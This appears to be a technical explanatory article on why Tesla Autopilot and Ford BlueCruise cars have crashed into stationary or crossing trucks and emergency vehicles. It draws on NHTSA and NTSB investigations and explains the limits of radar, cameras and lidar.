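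Better evidence came later from a Wall Street Journal video, transcribed by the language-learning site VoiceTube. The newspaper obtained footage and partial data from the car and reported that Autopilot was on. Tesla said the car had warned the driver 19 times to keep his hands on the wheel and had begun braking before impact. Unless it is known when the car braked and how hard, it is impossible to tell whether it responded usefully or only in the last instant.

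The Taiwanese driver was unhurt and told police that Autopilot was on. Taiwan English News' *Tesla on autopilot crashes into overturned truck* reports that he was travelling at around 110 km/h and braked as soon as he saw the truck. Gizmodo Australia's *Tesla Model 3 Drives Straight Into Overturned Truck* (2020) describes video of what looks like one attempt to brake just before impact, in daylight and clear weather. The video fits his account of braking but doesn't show whether Autopilot was on.

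The Walnut Creek crash closely resembles the one in Culver City. The car was again a 2014 Model S, and Fox 5 DC's *Feds suspect Tesla that hit fire truck in deadly I-680 crash* reports that the fire truck stood diagonally across the lanes with its lights on, shielding an earlier accident. This time the crash happened at about four in the morning, and the driver died. According to KGO's *Tesla that hit fire truck in deadly I-680 crash in Walnut Creek* (2023), Tesla told federal regulators that the crash involved its driver-assistance system. If Tesla filed this report under NHTSA's standing order, it means only that the system was active at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash.

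### NHTSA's count of crashes at emergency scenes

In August 2021, NHTSA opened a defect investigation into Teslas that had hit vehicles at the scenes of earlier incidents. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists 11 such crashes since January 2018, beginning with one in Culver City. They injured 17 people and killed one. The agency confirmed that either Autopilot or cruise control alone was on as each Tesla approached the scene. Most of the crashes happened after dark, at scenes marked by emergency lights, flares, an illuminated arrow board or road cones.

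The count rose to 16 by June 2022. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that investigators added six crashes, including some into attenuator trucks, which carry a large cushion to protect road crews from approaching traffic. They removed one crash, at Laguna Beach, because the parked vehicle was out of traffic and had no lights on.

Some of the sixteen collisions were with police cars rather than heavy vehicles. In Montgomery County, Texas, for example, a Model X struck police vehicles at 54 mph, injuring five officers. According to another Wall Street Journal video, also transcribed by VoiceTube, the car's drunk driver had obeyed 150 reminders to hold the wheel in 45 minutes. The newspaper also reported that the car recognised an obstacle 2.5 seconds and 37 yards before the crash. Those figures are inconsistent, since a car at 54 mph covers 37 yards in 1.4 seconds.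 If the distance is right, even immediate hard braking could not have stopped the car in time.

NHTSA found that forward collision warning activated immediately before impact in most of the 16 crashes, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than one second before impact, so saying that it was off at impact can be accurate but misleading.

Where video was available, an attentive driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. NHTSA had detailed data for 11 of the crashes, and in none of them did the driver take evasive action between five and two seconds before the collision. Yet the cars had detected hands on the wheel in all 11, and four had given no reminder during the final period of Autopilot use. Most of these drivers were meeting the monitoring system's requirements but still did not respond. Culver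 City was presumably not among the 11, since the car there had detected no hands for nearly four minutes.

Darkness and flashing lights may have contributed, but the count can't show how much. NHTSA selected these crashes because they happened at emergency scenes, which almost always have flashing lights. To show that the lights raised the risk, the agency would need to know how often cars on Autopilot passed similar scenes safely. The Culver City and Chiayi collisions happened in daylight.

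When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it did not publish a later total for crashes at emergency scenes. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (NHTSA, 2024) includes them in a broader group of 211 crashes, 13 of them fatal, in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path. This group also includes collisions with crossing trucks. In July 2023, a Model Y traveling at highway speed hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer in Warrenton, Virginia, and NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash.

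### How these crashes differ from those with crossing trucks

All six crashes in the comparison, and all 16 in NHTSA's count, happened on freeways or similar roads without junctions. Tesla intended Autosteer for such roads. Restricting Autopilot to them would have prevented its use in the Williston and Delray Beach crashes, but not in the Culver City crash.

A stopped vehicle has also usually been in place longer than a crossing one. At Fontana, the truck had overturned five minutes before the Tesla arrived, according to KABC's *Fatal Tesla crash on 210 Freeway near Fontana prompts investigation* (2021). Other traffic or darkness can limit the time to react by hiding a stopped vehicle, whereas at Delray Beach the truck driver's decision to cross limited it. A truck driver's failure to yield also does not help explain a collision with a parked fire truck.

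The impact also differs. At Culver City, the front of the car struck the truck's rear deck and corner, the airbags deployed, and the seat belt held the driver. The collision crushed the bonnet back and shattered the windscreen, but the driver reported no injuries, and his low speed helped protect him. The drivers in the crashes at Handan, Fontana, Putian and Walnut Creek all died.

These crashes often endanger people who are working at the scene or have stopped to help. The Fontana car hit the truck's driver and a motorist who had stopped to help him, seriously injuring both. *Feds investigating fatal crash where Tesla plowed into parked firetruck* (McMichael, 2023) reports that four firefighters went to hospital after the Walnut Creek crash.

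The cars also seem to have responded more often to stopped vehicles than to crossing ones, though usually too late. Most of the cars in NHTSA's count gave a warning and about half braked, while the two cars in the Florida crashes did neither. Two crashes are too few for a firm comparison, but the difference is consistent with Tesla's emergency braking at the time, which the company designed for rear-end collisions.

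## Why radar may ignore a truck across the road

Radar works in the dark, and a white trailer against a bright sky, which Tesla blamed for the Williston crash, does not affect it. The cars in the Florida and Culver City crashes all had radar. But conventional car radars measure height poorly or not at all, and any radar directly measures only the part of an object's movement that is towards or away from it. A truck crossing straight ahead can therefore produce almost the same reading as a road sign or a bridge, and carmakers have programmed their cars to give such readings less weight.

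### How radar measures distance, speed and direction

Modern car radars mostly work at around 77 GHz, where the radio waves are 3.9 millimetres long. *Depth-aware Fusion Method based on Image and 4D Radar Spectrum* (2025) outlines the usual processing, which begins with "chirps", short bursts of radio waves whose frequency rises steadily. The radar gets its measurements from the echoes in four steps:

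1. An echo from an object 100 metres away returns after 0.67 microseconds. By then the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance.
2. The radar sends many chirps in quick succession. If they are 20 microseconds apart and the car is closing at 30.8 metres a second, each round trip is 1.2 millimetres shorter than the last, almost a third of a wavelength. The echo's position in its wave cycle shifts by the same fraction, and the rate of this shift gives the closing speed.
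3. The echo reaches antennas mounted side by side at slightly different times, which gives the horizontal angle to the object.
4. Software keeps the echoes that stand out from their surroundings and discards the rest.

The last step leaves a sparse set of points. *RadarXFormer* (2026), a proposed method for combining radar with camera images, uses the data from before this step because extracting the points inevitably loses information.

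### What a crossing truck adds to the signal

The change in frequency caused by movement is the Doppler shift:

shift = 2 × radial speed / wavelength

The factor of two appears because movement shortens both the outward and the return path. Radial speed is speed along the line between the radar and the object, so sideways movement does not count. The Delray Beach speeds show how little of the truck's movement was left to measure, assuming that it crossed at right angles:

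- **The car's approach:** At 30.8 m/s, the shift is 2 × 30.8 / 0.00389, or about 15.8 kHz.
- **The truck's movement:** The truck was travelling at 4.9 m/s. For a part of it 2 degrees to one side of straight ahead, the radial speed is 4.9 × sin 2°, or 0.17 m/s. This changes the shift by about 88 Hz.

The truck's own movement therefore changes the reading by roughly 0.5%, but has no effect on the reading for a part of the truck directly ahead.

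The truck's movement, at 0.17 m/s, is close to the limit of what a car radar can resolve. A radar's speed resolution, the smallest difference in speed it can separate, is the wavelength divided by twice the time it spends collecting chirps for each measurement. Separating 0.17 m/s takes about 11 milliseconds. Car radars typically collect for a time on the order of 10 to 20 milliseconds, which gives a resolution of about 0.2 to 0.1 m/s.

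The software also has to subtract the car's own speed to determine whether an object is moving. A 1% error in that speed is 0.31 m/s, nearly twice the truck's contribution. The software can reduce the error by checking the car's speed against the many fixed objects around it, but it still needs a margin for error before it labels an object as moving.

This calculation slightly understates the motion radar can measure, because real trucks are long and seldom cross at exactly 90 degrees. When a 16-metre trailer is centred in front of a car 50 metres away, its ends are 9 degrees off the axis and have radial speeds of almost 0.8 m/s. Angling the truck 10 degrees towards the car adds about 0.85 m/s along its whole length. Both Florida trucks may have had some motion towards the car. The Williston truck was facing the oncoming car when it began its left turn, and the Delray Beach truck would have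 been facing the car by the end of its turn.

The flat side of a trailer acts like a mirror. The strongest echo comes from whichever part of the side squarely faces the radar, so the source of the echo stays in much the same place as the trailer moves past. This makes the crossing movement harder to detect by tracking the echo's angle over time. If the trailer is angled 10 degrees away from square, a perfectly flat side reflects most of the signal 20 degrees to one side, and the radar may receive little of it. Wheels, corners and fittings return echoes that move with the truck, but the software has to pick them out.

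### Why software discounts stationary objects

The software can subtract the car's own speed to sort objects into moving and stationary. Most stationary objects on a highway, such as signs, bridges, barriers and posts, are harmless. Some are directly ahead of the car for a while, such as a sign on the outside of a bend. A car that braked for all of them would be unusable, and false braking can cause a rear-end collision.

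Developers therefore use stationary-object filtering, which discards radar echoes from stationary objects or gives them less weight. A system may ignore a stationary object unless the camera confirms it or the radar has previously tracked it moving. The second rule keeps a car that slows to a halt ahead as a valid target, but excludes a fire truck that parked before the automated vehicle arrived.

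A crossing truck doesn't fit these categories well. It is moving, but its sideways motion produces little Doppler shift, so the software may group it with the signs and bridges. Even correctly labelling it as moving might not be enough. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) describes Ford's adaptive cruise control as designed to detect vehicles that are stationary or moving in the same direction as the car, a description that doesn't cover a truck moving across the road.

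### Why height is difficult to measure

If a radar could detect that an object was well above the road, it could safely ignore bridges without ignoring trailers. But the vertical angles are very small at the distances where the car has to decide. For example, a radar in the bumper might be half a metre above the road, with the middle of a trailer's side 2.6 metres up and the lower edge of an overhead sign 5.2 metres up.

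| Distance | Time at 69 mph | Angle up to trailer | Angle up to sign | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 4.9 s | 0.8° | 1.8° | 1.0° |
| 100 m | 3.2 s | 1.2° | 2.7° | 1.5° |
| 50 m | 1.6 s | 2.4° | 5.4° | 3.0° |
| 25 m | 0.8 s | 4.8° | 10.6° | 5.8° |

The Delray Beach car needed about 68 metres of hard braking to stop. At that distance, the difference is still only 2.2 degrees, so by the time the two objects are easy to tell apart, the car is too close to stop.

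These figures assume a flat road. If the road instead drops by 3 metres over the next 100 metres and then passes under a bridge with 5.2 metres of clearance, the underside of the bridge is only 2.2 metres above the road surface at the car's position. On a flat road, the side of a trailer would be at that height. Even a perfect measurement of the angle would not distinguish the bridge from a trailer without information about the slope ahead.

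The open space beneath a trailer also makes it harder for radar to detect. At Delray Beach, the trailer's lower edge was 1.1 metres above the road, so a level line from a bumper-mounted radar would have passed underneath. Some of the signal goes through the gap and reflects off whatever lies beyond, which can make the road look partly clear.

Radar waves also bounce off the road surface. An echo from the middle of the trailer's side can reach the radar directly or after bouncing off the road, and at 100 metres the second path is about 2.6 centimetres longer. The two echoes strengthen or weaken each other depending on how their waves line up. Over the next 13 metres of travel, the difference between the paths grows by a full wavelength, so the echo from a single point on the trailer can fade and recover. The reflected path also creates a false image below the road. A radar that cannot separate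 this image from the real object may place the object too low.

### Tesla's list of harmless structures

Tesla described the problem in September 2016, four months after the Williston crash, when it announced a software update that gave radar a larger role. According to Fortune (2016), the company explained that metal appears very bright on radar, particularly when it is concave, so the bottom of a drinks can on the road could be mistaken for a large and dangerous object.

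Overhead structures were harder to handle. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016) reproduces Tesla's explanation that a sign on a rise, or a bridge where the road dips, "often looks like a collision course". Navigation data and GPS heights were too inaccurate to show whether the car would pass underneath, and by the time the slope changed, it was too late to brake.

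Tesla's solution was to learn which stationary objects were harmless. At first, its cars would only record the objects' positions and compare when the software would have braked with what the driver did. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add it to what *Upgrading Autopilot*, as reproduced by Tech Insider, calls a "geocoded whitelist". Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, the cars would begin to brake mildly for objects detected only by radar, according to Electrek's copy of the same text.

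Listing known bridges and signs is, in principle, a sensible approach to crossing trucks. A truck would not be on the list, so the car could take its echo more seriously. But a radar that can't measure height might confuse a truck with a listed sign nearby.

The Delray Beach car hit its trailer without braking, two and a half years after the 2016 announcement. Tesla told the NTSB that the camera and radar never agreed on an object to brake for, which suggests that this car's emergency braking still needed both sensors. The announcement is good evidence that Tesla knew about the trade-off, but much weaker evidence of how any particular car behaved. Neither Florida investigation established that the radar detected the truck and the software then discarded the detection.

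### Ford's speed cut-off

Ford's choice to have its BlueCruise system disregard stationary objects at high speed is better documented. BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in which Mustang Mach-E SUVs using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at night, killing three people. Neither crash involved a heavy vehicle, but both show the consequences of this design.

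The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024. A Ford Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph in the centre lane of Interstate 10 hit a stopped Honda CR-V moments after the car ahead had swerved around it. Eight days later, in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra at about 72 mph in a roadworks zone with a 45 mph limit, pushing it into a Toyota Prius. Another car had just swerved out of the way there too. In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the collision.

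Both cars were travelling too fast for their adaptive cruise control to respond to a stationary vehicle. According to NHTSA, Ford designed the system not to respond to stationary objects when the car is travelling at 62 mph or faster. The NTSB puts the threshold at 65 mph and defines a stationary object as one the sensors have never interpreted as moving. The agencies do not explain why their thresholds differ, but the difference did not affect these crashes.

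Ford told the NTSB that it was concerned about mistaking signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for vehicles, and about the effect of sudden braking on surrounding traffic. It also said that errors are more likely at long range, where a faster car has to start braking. The geometry supports this. Cruise control braking at a moderate 3.5 metres per second squared needs about 110 metres to stop a car from 62 mph and 157 metres from 74 mph. At 157 metres, the trailer and the sign in the earlier example are less than one degree apart.

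The cut-off did not apply to automatic emergency braking, which can detect vehicles at speeds up to the car's maximum, according to the owner's manual. But Ford representatives told the NTSB that they would not expect current systems combining radar and cameras to reach the confidence level needed to brake for a stationary vehicle in conditions like those of the two crashes. Ford nevertheless allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, and the manual did not mention the cruise-control cut-off.

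The Philadelphia car's BlueCruise module recorded a moving vehicle, probably the one that had swerved away, 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact. It recorded a stationary vehicle only in the last 0.4 seconds. The camera system had detected no threat, so the NTSB thought this detection most likely came from radar. The system's confidence in the detection was too low for it to request emergency braking. Even braking at 1 g from that moment would have slowed the car by only about 9 mph.

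The module recorded only the vehicle the system had selected as the one ahead, so the radar may have received an echo from the Elantra earlier without the software selecting it. Either way, the cut-off is not a complete explanation, because emergency braking had no such limit and still failed.

The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to the drivers, who were probably distracted and relied too much on the automation. The Philadelphia driver was also impaired by alcohol. The board cited the system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle as a contributing factor only in San Antonio. In Philadelphia, it cited the driver's speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting function properly with BlueCruise.

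The NTSB asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that would, among other things, set maximum speeds for such systems based on what they can do. It did not recommend that Ford remove the cut-off. Such guidelines seem a better remedy, because removing the cut-off would bring back the false braking it was meant to prevent.

### NHTSA's investigation of BlueCruise

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in April 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in January 2025. The analysis covers an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024. Besides the two fatal crashes, NHTSA identified four others in which a Ford hit a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in its lane. Two involved Mach-Es with BlueCruise, and two involved other Ford models with a hands-on system that uses the same kind of cruise control.

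The agency also reviewed 2,004 reports of incidents without a crash, including some involving these other models. It found a pattern of complaints that the cruise control had not responded to a stopped or slow vehicle, so the driver had to brake hard or emergency braking intervened. The cut-off could explain some of these failures, but not those involving vehicles that the sensors had correctly identified as moving.

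NHTSA provisionally concluded that limits in detecting stationary vehicles at highway speeds and at night "appear to be factors". It requested more information in June 2025, and Ford (2025) submitted amended answers that September. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* described the investigation as still under way in early 2026. As of October 2026, there appears to have been no recall or announcement that the case has closed.

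Jacobs, in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*, reported Ford's response that its safeguards worked as designed and that most incidents resulted from inattention or misuse. That may be true, but it does not answer the concern that the design itself allows a cruise control to ignore a stopped car at 74 mph.

### What imaging radar changes

Imaging radar, often called 4D radar, has antennas arranged vertically as well as horizontally. It can therefore measure the vertical angle to an object in addition to its distance, horizontal angle and radial speed. If the measurement is good enough, a car can ignore a stationary echo 5 metres above the road and brake for one at 2 metres.

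Separating two objects 1.5 degrees apart, like the trailer and sign at 100 metres, takes a vertical array about 15 centimetres tall, or an equivalent made by combining signals from several transmitters and receivers. Research on existing sensors suggests that this is achievable but not yet routine. The radar recordings used in *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026) divide 30 degrees of vertical angle into 37 steps of about 0.8 degrees, or 1.4 metres of height at 100 metres. These steps are just small enough to place the middle of a trailer and an overhead sign in different steps, provided the radar's beam is equally narrow, but too large to reliably separate the roof of a 4.1-metre trailer from a sign 1.1 metres above it.

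The paper calls this resolution coarse, and its method discards the height altogether, keeping only the strongest echo from the 37 steps. The paper describes this as standard practice. The choice is reasonable because the method is meant to describe the scene in bad weather, not to trigger emergency braking. But it shows that software may not use height even when the radar can measure it.

Another approach combines echoes collected as the car moves, to simulate a larger antenna, and compares signals from antennas at different heights. *Automotive Elevation Mapping with Interferometric Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2025) reports locating nearby objects to within centimetres in controlled tests, under conditions very different from approaching a trailer at 69 mph. Accuracy was lower in tests on a vehicle, where the objects were farther away and the echoes weaker. The paper identifies the array's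 low vertical resolution as a main limit on accuracy. Above a certain vehicle speed, false features also begin to appear in the image.

Objects can also be hard to identify with imaging radar. *Refining Roadside 4D Radar Vehicle Classification Using Point-Cloud Dispersion* (2026) tested a radar beside an urban road and found that it often confused cars with motorcycles. This would matter little to a system that brakes for any solid object in its path, but more to one that must first recognise the object as a vehicle.

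An imaging radar's Doppler measurement still gives only radial speed, the speed at which an object moves toward or away from the radar, so a truck crossing straight ahead still looks almost stationary. But the software can rule out more of the bridges and signs, so it has less reason to ignore stationary objects. It must still deal with reflections from the road and changes in slope. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of the field, describes methods for suppressing unwanted echoes and sharpening angle measurements as still developing rapidly. None of these results is a measurement of how reliably a car with imaging radar brakes for a crossing trailer at highway speed.

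## Why cameras and trained detectors can miss a trailer

A camera can measure sideways motion and distinguish a trailer from a bridge by its appearance, both of which radar does badly. From 100 metres away, a truck crossing at the Delray Beach speed of 4.9 metres a second moves sideways by almost 3 degrees every second, which is easy to measure in a picture. But the software that interprets the picture learns from examples, and the side of a trailer, though large, differs in several ways from what those examples usually show.

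### From picture to tracked object

A typical system processes the view ahead in five steps:

1. **Image:** A lens focuses light onto a sensor, and each pixel records how much arrives. The camera adjusts its exposure so that the picture is neither too dark nor too bright.
2. **Network:** A neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, picks out edges, then parts such as wheels and lamps, then whole objects. Developers train it by running it on labelled pictures and adjusting the numbers to reduce its errors.
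3. **Class and box:** For each possible object, the network produces a class (such as car, truck or pedestrian), a box around it and a confidence score. Software discards anything that scores below a threshold.
4. **Distance:** The software estimates how far away the object is from its apparent size, its position in the picture and other cues.
5. **Track:** The software links detections in successive pictures to work out the object's speed and direction. It commonly waits for several detections in a row before it accepts that the object is real.

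If the network scores a trailer too low in the third step, the system does not estimate the trailer's distance or track it. Intermittent detection can be almost as bad, because each gap may restart the wait in the fifth step.

Some newer systems merge these steps. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla describes its software as an "end-to-end driving network", meaning that training shapes the whole process from camera images to driving. Such a network still has to extract the same information from the images, but it can be harder to tell which step failed.

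### A large object with few features

Its size alone should make a trailer easy to detect. Take a camera 1.4 metres above the road, with a picture 1,280 pixels wide that covers 50 degrees. The side of a 16-metre trailer, three metres tall from floor to roof, would appear at these sizes:

| Distance | Time at 69 mph | Width in picture | Height in picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 4.9 s | 146 pixels | 27 pixels |
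| 100 m | 3.2 s | 220 pixels | 41 pixels |
| 50 m | 1.6 s | 439 pixels | 82 pixels |
| 25 m | 0.8 s | 878 pixels | 165 pixels |
| 17 m | 0.6 s | Fills the picture | 242 pixels |

At any of the longer distances, the trailer covers about 18 times the area of a car seen from behind, but its pixels contain little detail, which matters more than its size.

Cars follow trucks far more often than they meet them side-on, so an ordinary set of driving images has many trailer backs, with doors, lamps and number plates, and few trailer sides. A detector trained on them can learn to rely on the doors and lamps, then give a low confidence score to a trailer that shows neither. More images of crossing trailers would help, but developers have to simulate them or wait for their cars to encounter some. They also need images of tankers, flatbeds, car carriers and trailers covered in advertising.

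Neural networks detect objects from local changes in brightness, and a plain white panel has almost none except at its outline. A plain panel can also hide the trailer's movement. As the trailer slides past, each part of the panel looks like the part before it, so the image changes mainly at the ends, wheels and markings.

The edge of the picture can cut off a trailer's ends and wheels, but this is a weaker explanation for crashes at highway speed. In the example, a centred trailer fills the picture only at 17 metres, too late for braking to help much. When the Delray Beach truck began to cross, the car was about 123 metres away, and at that distance the example camera would have covered 57 metres to either side. Cut-off trailers matter more in slow traffic, where a car can still stop within a few metres.

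An overturned truck, like those at Chiayi and Fontana, is even harder to detect. The side facing the camera may be the roof, which is another blank panel, or the underside, whose axles and pipes appear in few training images. The wheels may be in the air or out of sight, and the lamps may be stacked vertically. The network may never have been trained on a similar image labeled "truck".

### Estimating distance from a flat picture

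One cue to distance is apparent size:

distance = focal length × real height / height in the picture

The example camera has a focal length of 1,372 pixels. A three-metre panel that appears 41 pixels tall is therefore 1,372 × 3 / 41, or about 100 metres, away. A one-pixel measuring error changes the result by roughly 2.4 metres. For a car 1.5 metres tall at the same distance, the same error would change it by about 5 metres, so by this measure the distance to a trailer should be easier to estimate.

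To calculate a vehicle's distance, the software has to assume the vehicle's real height. Most cars are similar in height, but "truck" can mean anything from a delivery van to a tractor-trailer. If the assumed height is 10% too large, the calculated distance is also 10% too large, which is an error of ten metres at 100 metres.

A trailer's length causes another error, because many detectors estimate the position of an object's centre. From behind, the centre of a 16-metre trailer is eight metres beyond its doors, and the camera image doesn't show how long the trailer is. If the software mistakes it for an eight-metre truck, it will put the centre four metres too close, even if it locates the doors perfectly. This error grows with the length of the vehicle.

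The other main cue to distance is where an object meets the road. On a flat road, nearer points on the ground appear lower in the picture. A car's tyres clearly mark where it meets the road, but a trailer touches the road only at its wheels, which may be dark, hidden or far from the centre of the view.

If the software mistakes the lower edge of the trailer's body for the line where the trailer meets the road, it overestimates the distance. With that edge 1.1 metres above the road, as at Delray Beach, and the camera at 1.4 metres, the edge is only 0.3 metres below the camera. The calculated distance is then 1.4 / 0.3, or about 4.7, times the true distance, so a trailer 50 metres away seems to be 233 metres away. Slopes and the car tilting forward or back also cause errors. If the camera's angle is off by up to a tenth of a degree either way, the estimate for an object 100 metres away can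 range from 89 to 114 metres.

Modern networks learn to combine these cues instead of applying one formula, and they can compare successive images or views from several cameras. This makes such an extreme error less likely. But a network still has less information when the wheels are hidden and the vehicle's dimensions are unfamiliar.

### How researchers measure accuracy on large vehicles

Camera-only detectors have generally scored much lower on trailers than on cars in nuScenes, one of the main public tests, which uses driving scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore. The test scores cars, trucks, buses and trailers separately by average precision, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real objects found, across all confidence thresholds.

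The scoring rules make these results hard to apply to braking. A detection counts as correct if its centre is close enough to the object's true centre, and the score averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. A detector that locates the back of a 16-metre trailer exactly but estimates its length as 10 metres misplaces the centre by 3 metres. The detection fails at three of the four limits, although a car could brake safely using it.

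However, the test only scores detection of vehicles up to 50 metres away, which is less than the braking distance of the Delray Beach car. So even a perfect score on trailers would not show that a detector finds them early enough for a car to stop from highway speed.

A shortage of training examples is probably not the only reason detectors have low accuracy on large vehicles. In *SeaBird*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that leading detectors using a single forward-facing image struggled with large objects even on KITTI-360, a German dataset with nearly equal numbers of large and small objects. As a remedy, they changed how training penalises errors in distance.

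Detectors usually train with a regression loss, a penalty based on the size of the error in metres. SeaBird instead maps the area that each object occupies as seen from above and trains this step with the dice loss, a penalty based on overlap:

dice loss = 1 − 2 × overlap / (predicted area + true area)

If a detector gets a vehicle's shape right but places it two metres too far away, the dice loss depends on how much the predicted and true positions still overlap. A 16-metre trailer seen from behind still overlaps by 14 metres, giving a loss of 0.13, compared with 0.44 for a 4.5-metre car. Random errors in distance therefore disturb training less when the object is long. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for large objects, the dice loss is more robust to such noise than regression losses. They report significant improvements on KITTI-360 and better results from two existing detectors on nuScenes,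 with the largest gains on large objects.

This result suggests that simply adding more pictures of trailers will not be enough. It is less clear how much the method helps with a trailer lying across the road, because a distance error then shifts the trailer's estimated position along its width, which is only about 2.6 metres. The same two-metre error leaves 0.6 metres of overlap and a loss of 0.77, worse than for the car seen from behind. An average score for all trailers would hide any difference between those seen from behind and those seen from the side.

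### The white trailer and the "brightly lit sky"

Tesla's explanation for the Williston crash, a white trailer against a "brightly lit sky", is geometrically plausible. On a flat road, anything higher than the camera appears above the horizon in the image. For the example camera, that would include 90% of a trailer side that runs from 1.1 to 4.1 metres above the road. If there were no trees or buildings behind the trailer, most of its outline would be against the sky.

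The lighting makes the explanation less convincing. The sun was high behind the car, so it lit the side of the trailer the car was approaching. A sunlit white panel is usually brighter than clear sky opposite the sun, so some contrast should have remained unless the camera's exposure turned both completely white. Only the camera's images could show whether that happened.

The NTSB's explanation was that the system was not designed to handle trucks crossing the car's path. This explanation does not depend on the weather or the trailer's colour. NHTSA described the same limit across the industry. *Tesla Autopilot Crash Probe Report Released* quotes the agency as saying that emergency braking systems up to the 2016 model year were not designed to work reliably in all types of crash, including "crossing path collisions". The NTSB listed the car's collision warning and emergency braking among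 the factors that did not affect the crash, although neither had activated.

The Model S had also done very well in IIHS's tests of automatic braking, which at the time simulated approaching another car from behind. Tesla confirmed that the Williston car's braking software did not differ significantly from the version IIHS tested. A car could therefore meet every requirement of these tests and still not respond to the side of a truck.

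The Delray Beach crash is the better test of Tesla's explanation because it happened before dawn, with no bright sky, and a newer Tesla model again failed to brake. Low contrast may have contributed at Williston, but the design limit accounts for both crashes. The design limit is also more serious because it applies to every crossing truck, not just white ones against a bright sky.

### Detecting an obstacle without naming it

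A car can stop for a trailer without identifying it as one. Occupancy prediction makes use of this by dividing the space around the car into small cubes and estimating whether each one is filled. With half-metre cubes, a trailer's side would appear as a wall 32 cubes long and six high. An overturned truck or a fallen load would also fill cubes, even if the network had no class for it.

The method reduces the need to recognise the vehicle, but estimating distance is still difficult. At 100 metres, a half-metre cube is only seven pixels wide in the example picture, and a 10% error in distance misplaces the wall by 20 cubes. Research versions often cover only about 40 to 50 metres around the car. Unfamiliar surfaces and lighting can still mislead the network, because developers have to train it to recognise filled space, often with lidar measurements as the correct answers.

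An accurate occupancy map shows the space under a trailer's floor as empty. The software that plans the car's path must therefore check that the space is high enough for the whole car, including the windscreen and roof.

Another remedy is to detect unknown objects explicitly. One kind of network learns the features that objects share, such as a closed outline that stands up from the road. Another kind flags parts of the image that don't fit any of its known classes well. Either could detect a truck lying on its side.

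Methods that flag unknown objects can fail if the network confidently mistakes a blank trailer panel for sky or open road, because the panel then doesn't register as unknown. Lowering the threshold for flagging an object catches more of these cases but produces more false alarms from shadows, spray and exhaust. At 30 pictures a second, even one false alarm per million pictures would mean about one every nine hours of driving. Requiring several successive detections removes many false alarms but delays the response, and at 69 mph the car travels about three metres every tenth of a second.

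### What lidar adds and where it falls short

Lidar measures distance directly, so the software does not need to assume a trailer's height or locate its wheels. It supplies its own light, so it works at night. It detects white panels well because white paint reflects a lot of light and lidar does not need texture. Several measurements at about the same distance, well above the road and across the car's path, are strong evidence of an obstacle even if the software can't classify it.

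Lidar measurements become sparser with distance. An older lidar with 32 laser beams might have rows of measurements 1.3 degrees apart. At a range of 100 metres, that is a gap of 2.3 metres, so only one or two rows would hit the three-metre-high side of a trailer. Beyond about 130 metres, the whole side could fit between two rows. A newer sensor with rows 0.1 degrees apart would place about 17 rows on the trailer at 100 metres.

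Lidar's range also depends on the surface it hits. A dark panel that reflects 10% of the light returns an eighth as much as a white one that reflects 80%. A polished tanker can reflect most of a pulse away from the sensor, as a mirror would. Software then has to separate the vehicle from the road, which is harder over a crest. Trained lidar detectors can also perform poorly if their training data contains too few unusual examples.

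Fog affects lidar more than it affects radar. One standard definition of visibility is the distance at which a beam of light falls to 5% of its original strength. If that distance is 200 metres, a lidar pulse that travels to a truck 100 metres away and back loses 95% of its light to the fog, on top of its normal losses. The droplets also reflect some light back to the sensor.

### Tesla's move to cameras only

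Tesla, by contrast, began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone in mid-2021, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that Tesla also turned off the radar in older cars that had it. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said vision had become so good that "radar actually reduced SNR", the ratio of useful signal to noise.

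This argument has some basis, because readings from a radar that confuses bridges with trailers will often conflict with the camera's. Musk also argued that people drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. But fog and glare impair people as well as cameras, and removing radar took away an independent measurement of distance that is largely unaffected by either condition. Jalopnik says that poor visibility has little effect on radar or lidar, which is broadly right for radar but understates the effect of thick fog on lidar.

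### NHTSA's investigation of poor visibility

Since 2024, NHTSA has been investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system that also works on city streets, performs when glare, fog or dust degrades the cameras' view. Four crash reports prompted the investigation. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the notice that closed the first stage, lists nine crashes. One was fatal and another caused an injury. According to Jalopnik, the person who died was a pedestrian.

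NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. The opening notice covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles from model years 2016 to 2026, up from 2,410,002 in the first stage, and adds six recent incidents that may be related. An engineering analysis can lead to a recall, but Land Line notes that NHTSA may also find no defect and close the case.

The alleged defect is specifically in the "degradation detection system", software that should recognise when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. This is difficult because a network can produce the same output for an empty road as for one hidden by glare. Without a warning, the driver has no sign that the system is missing a hazard.

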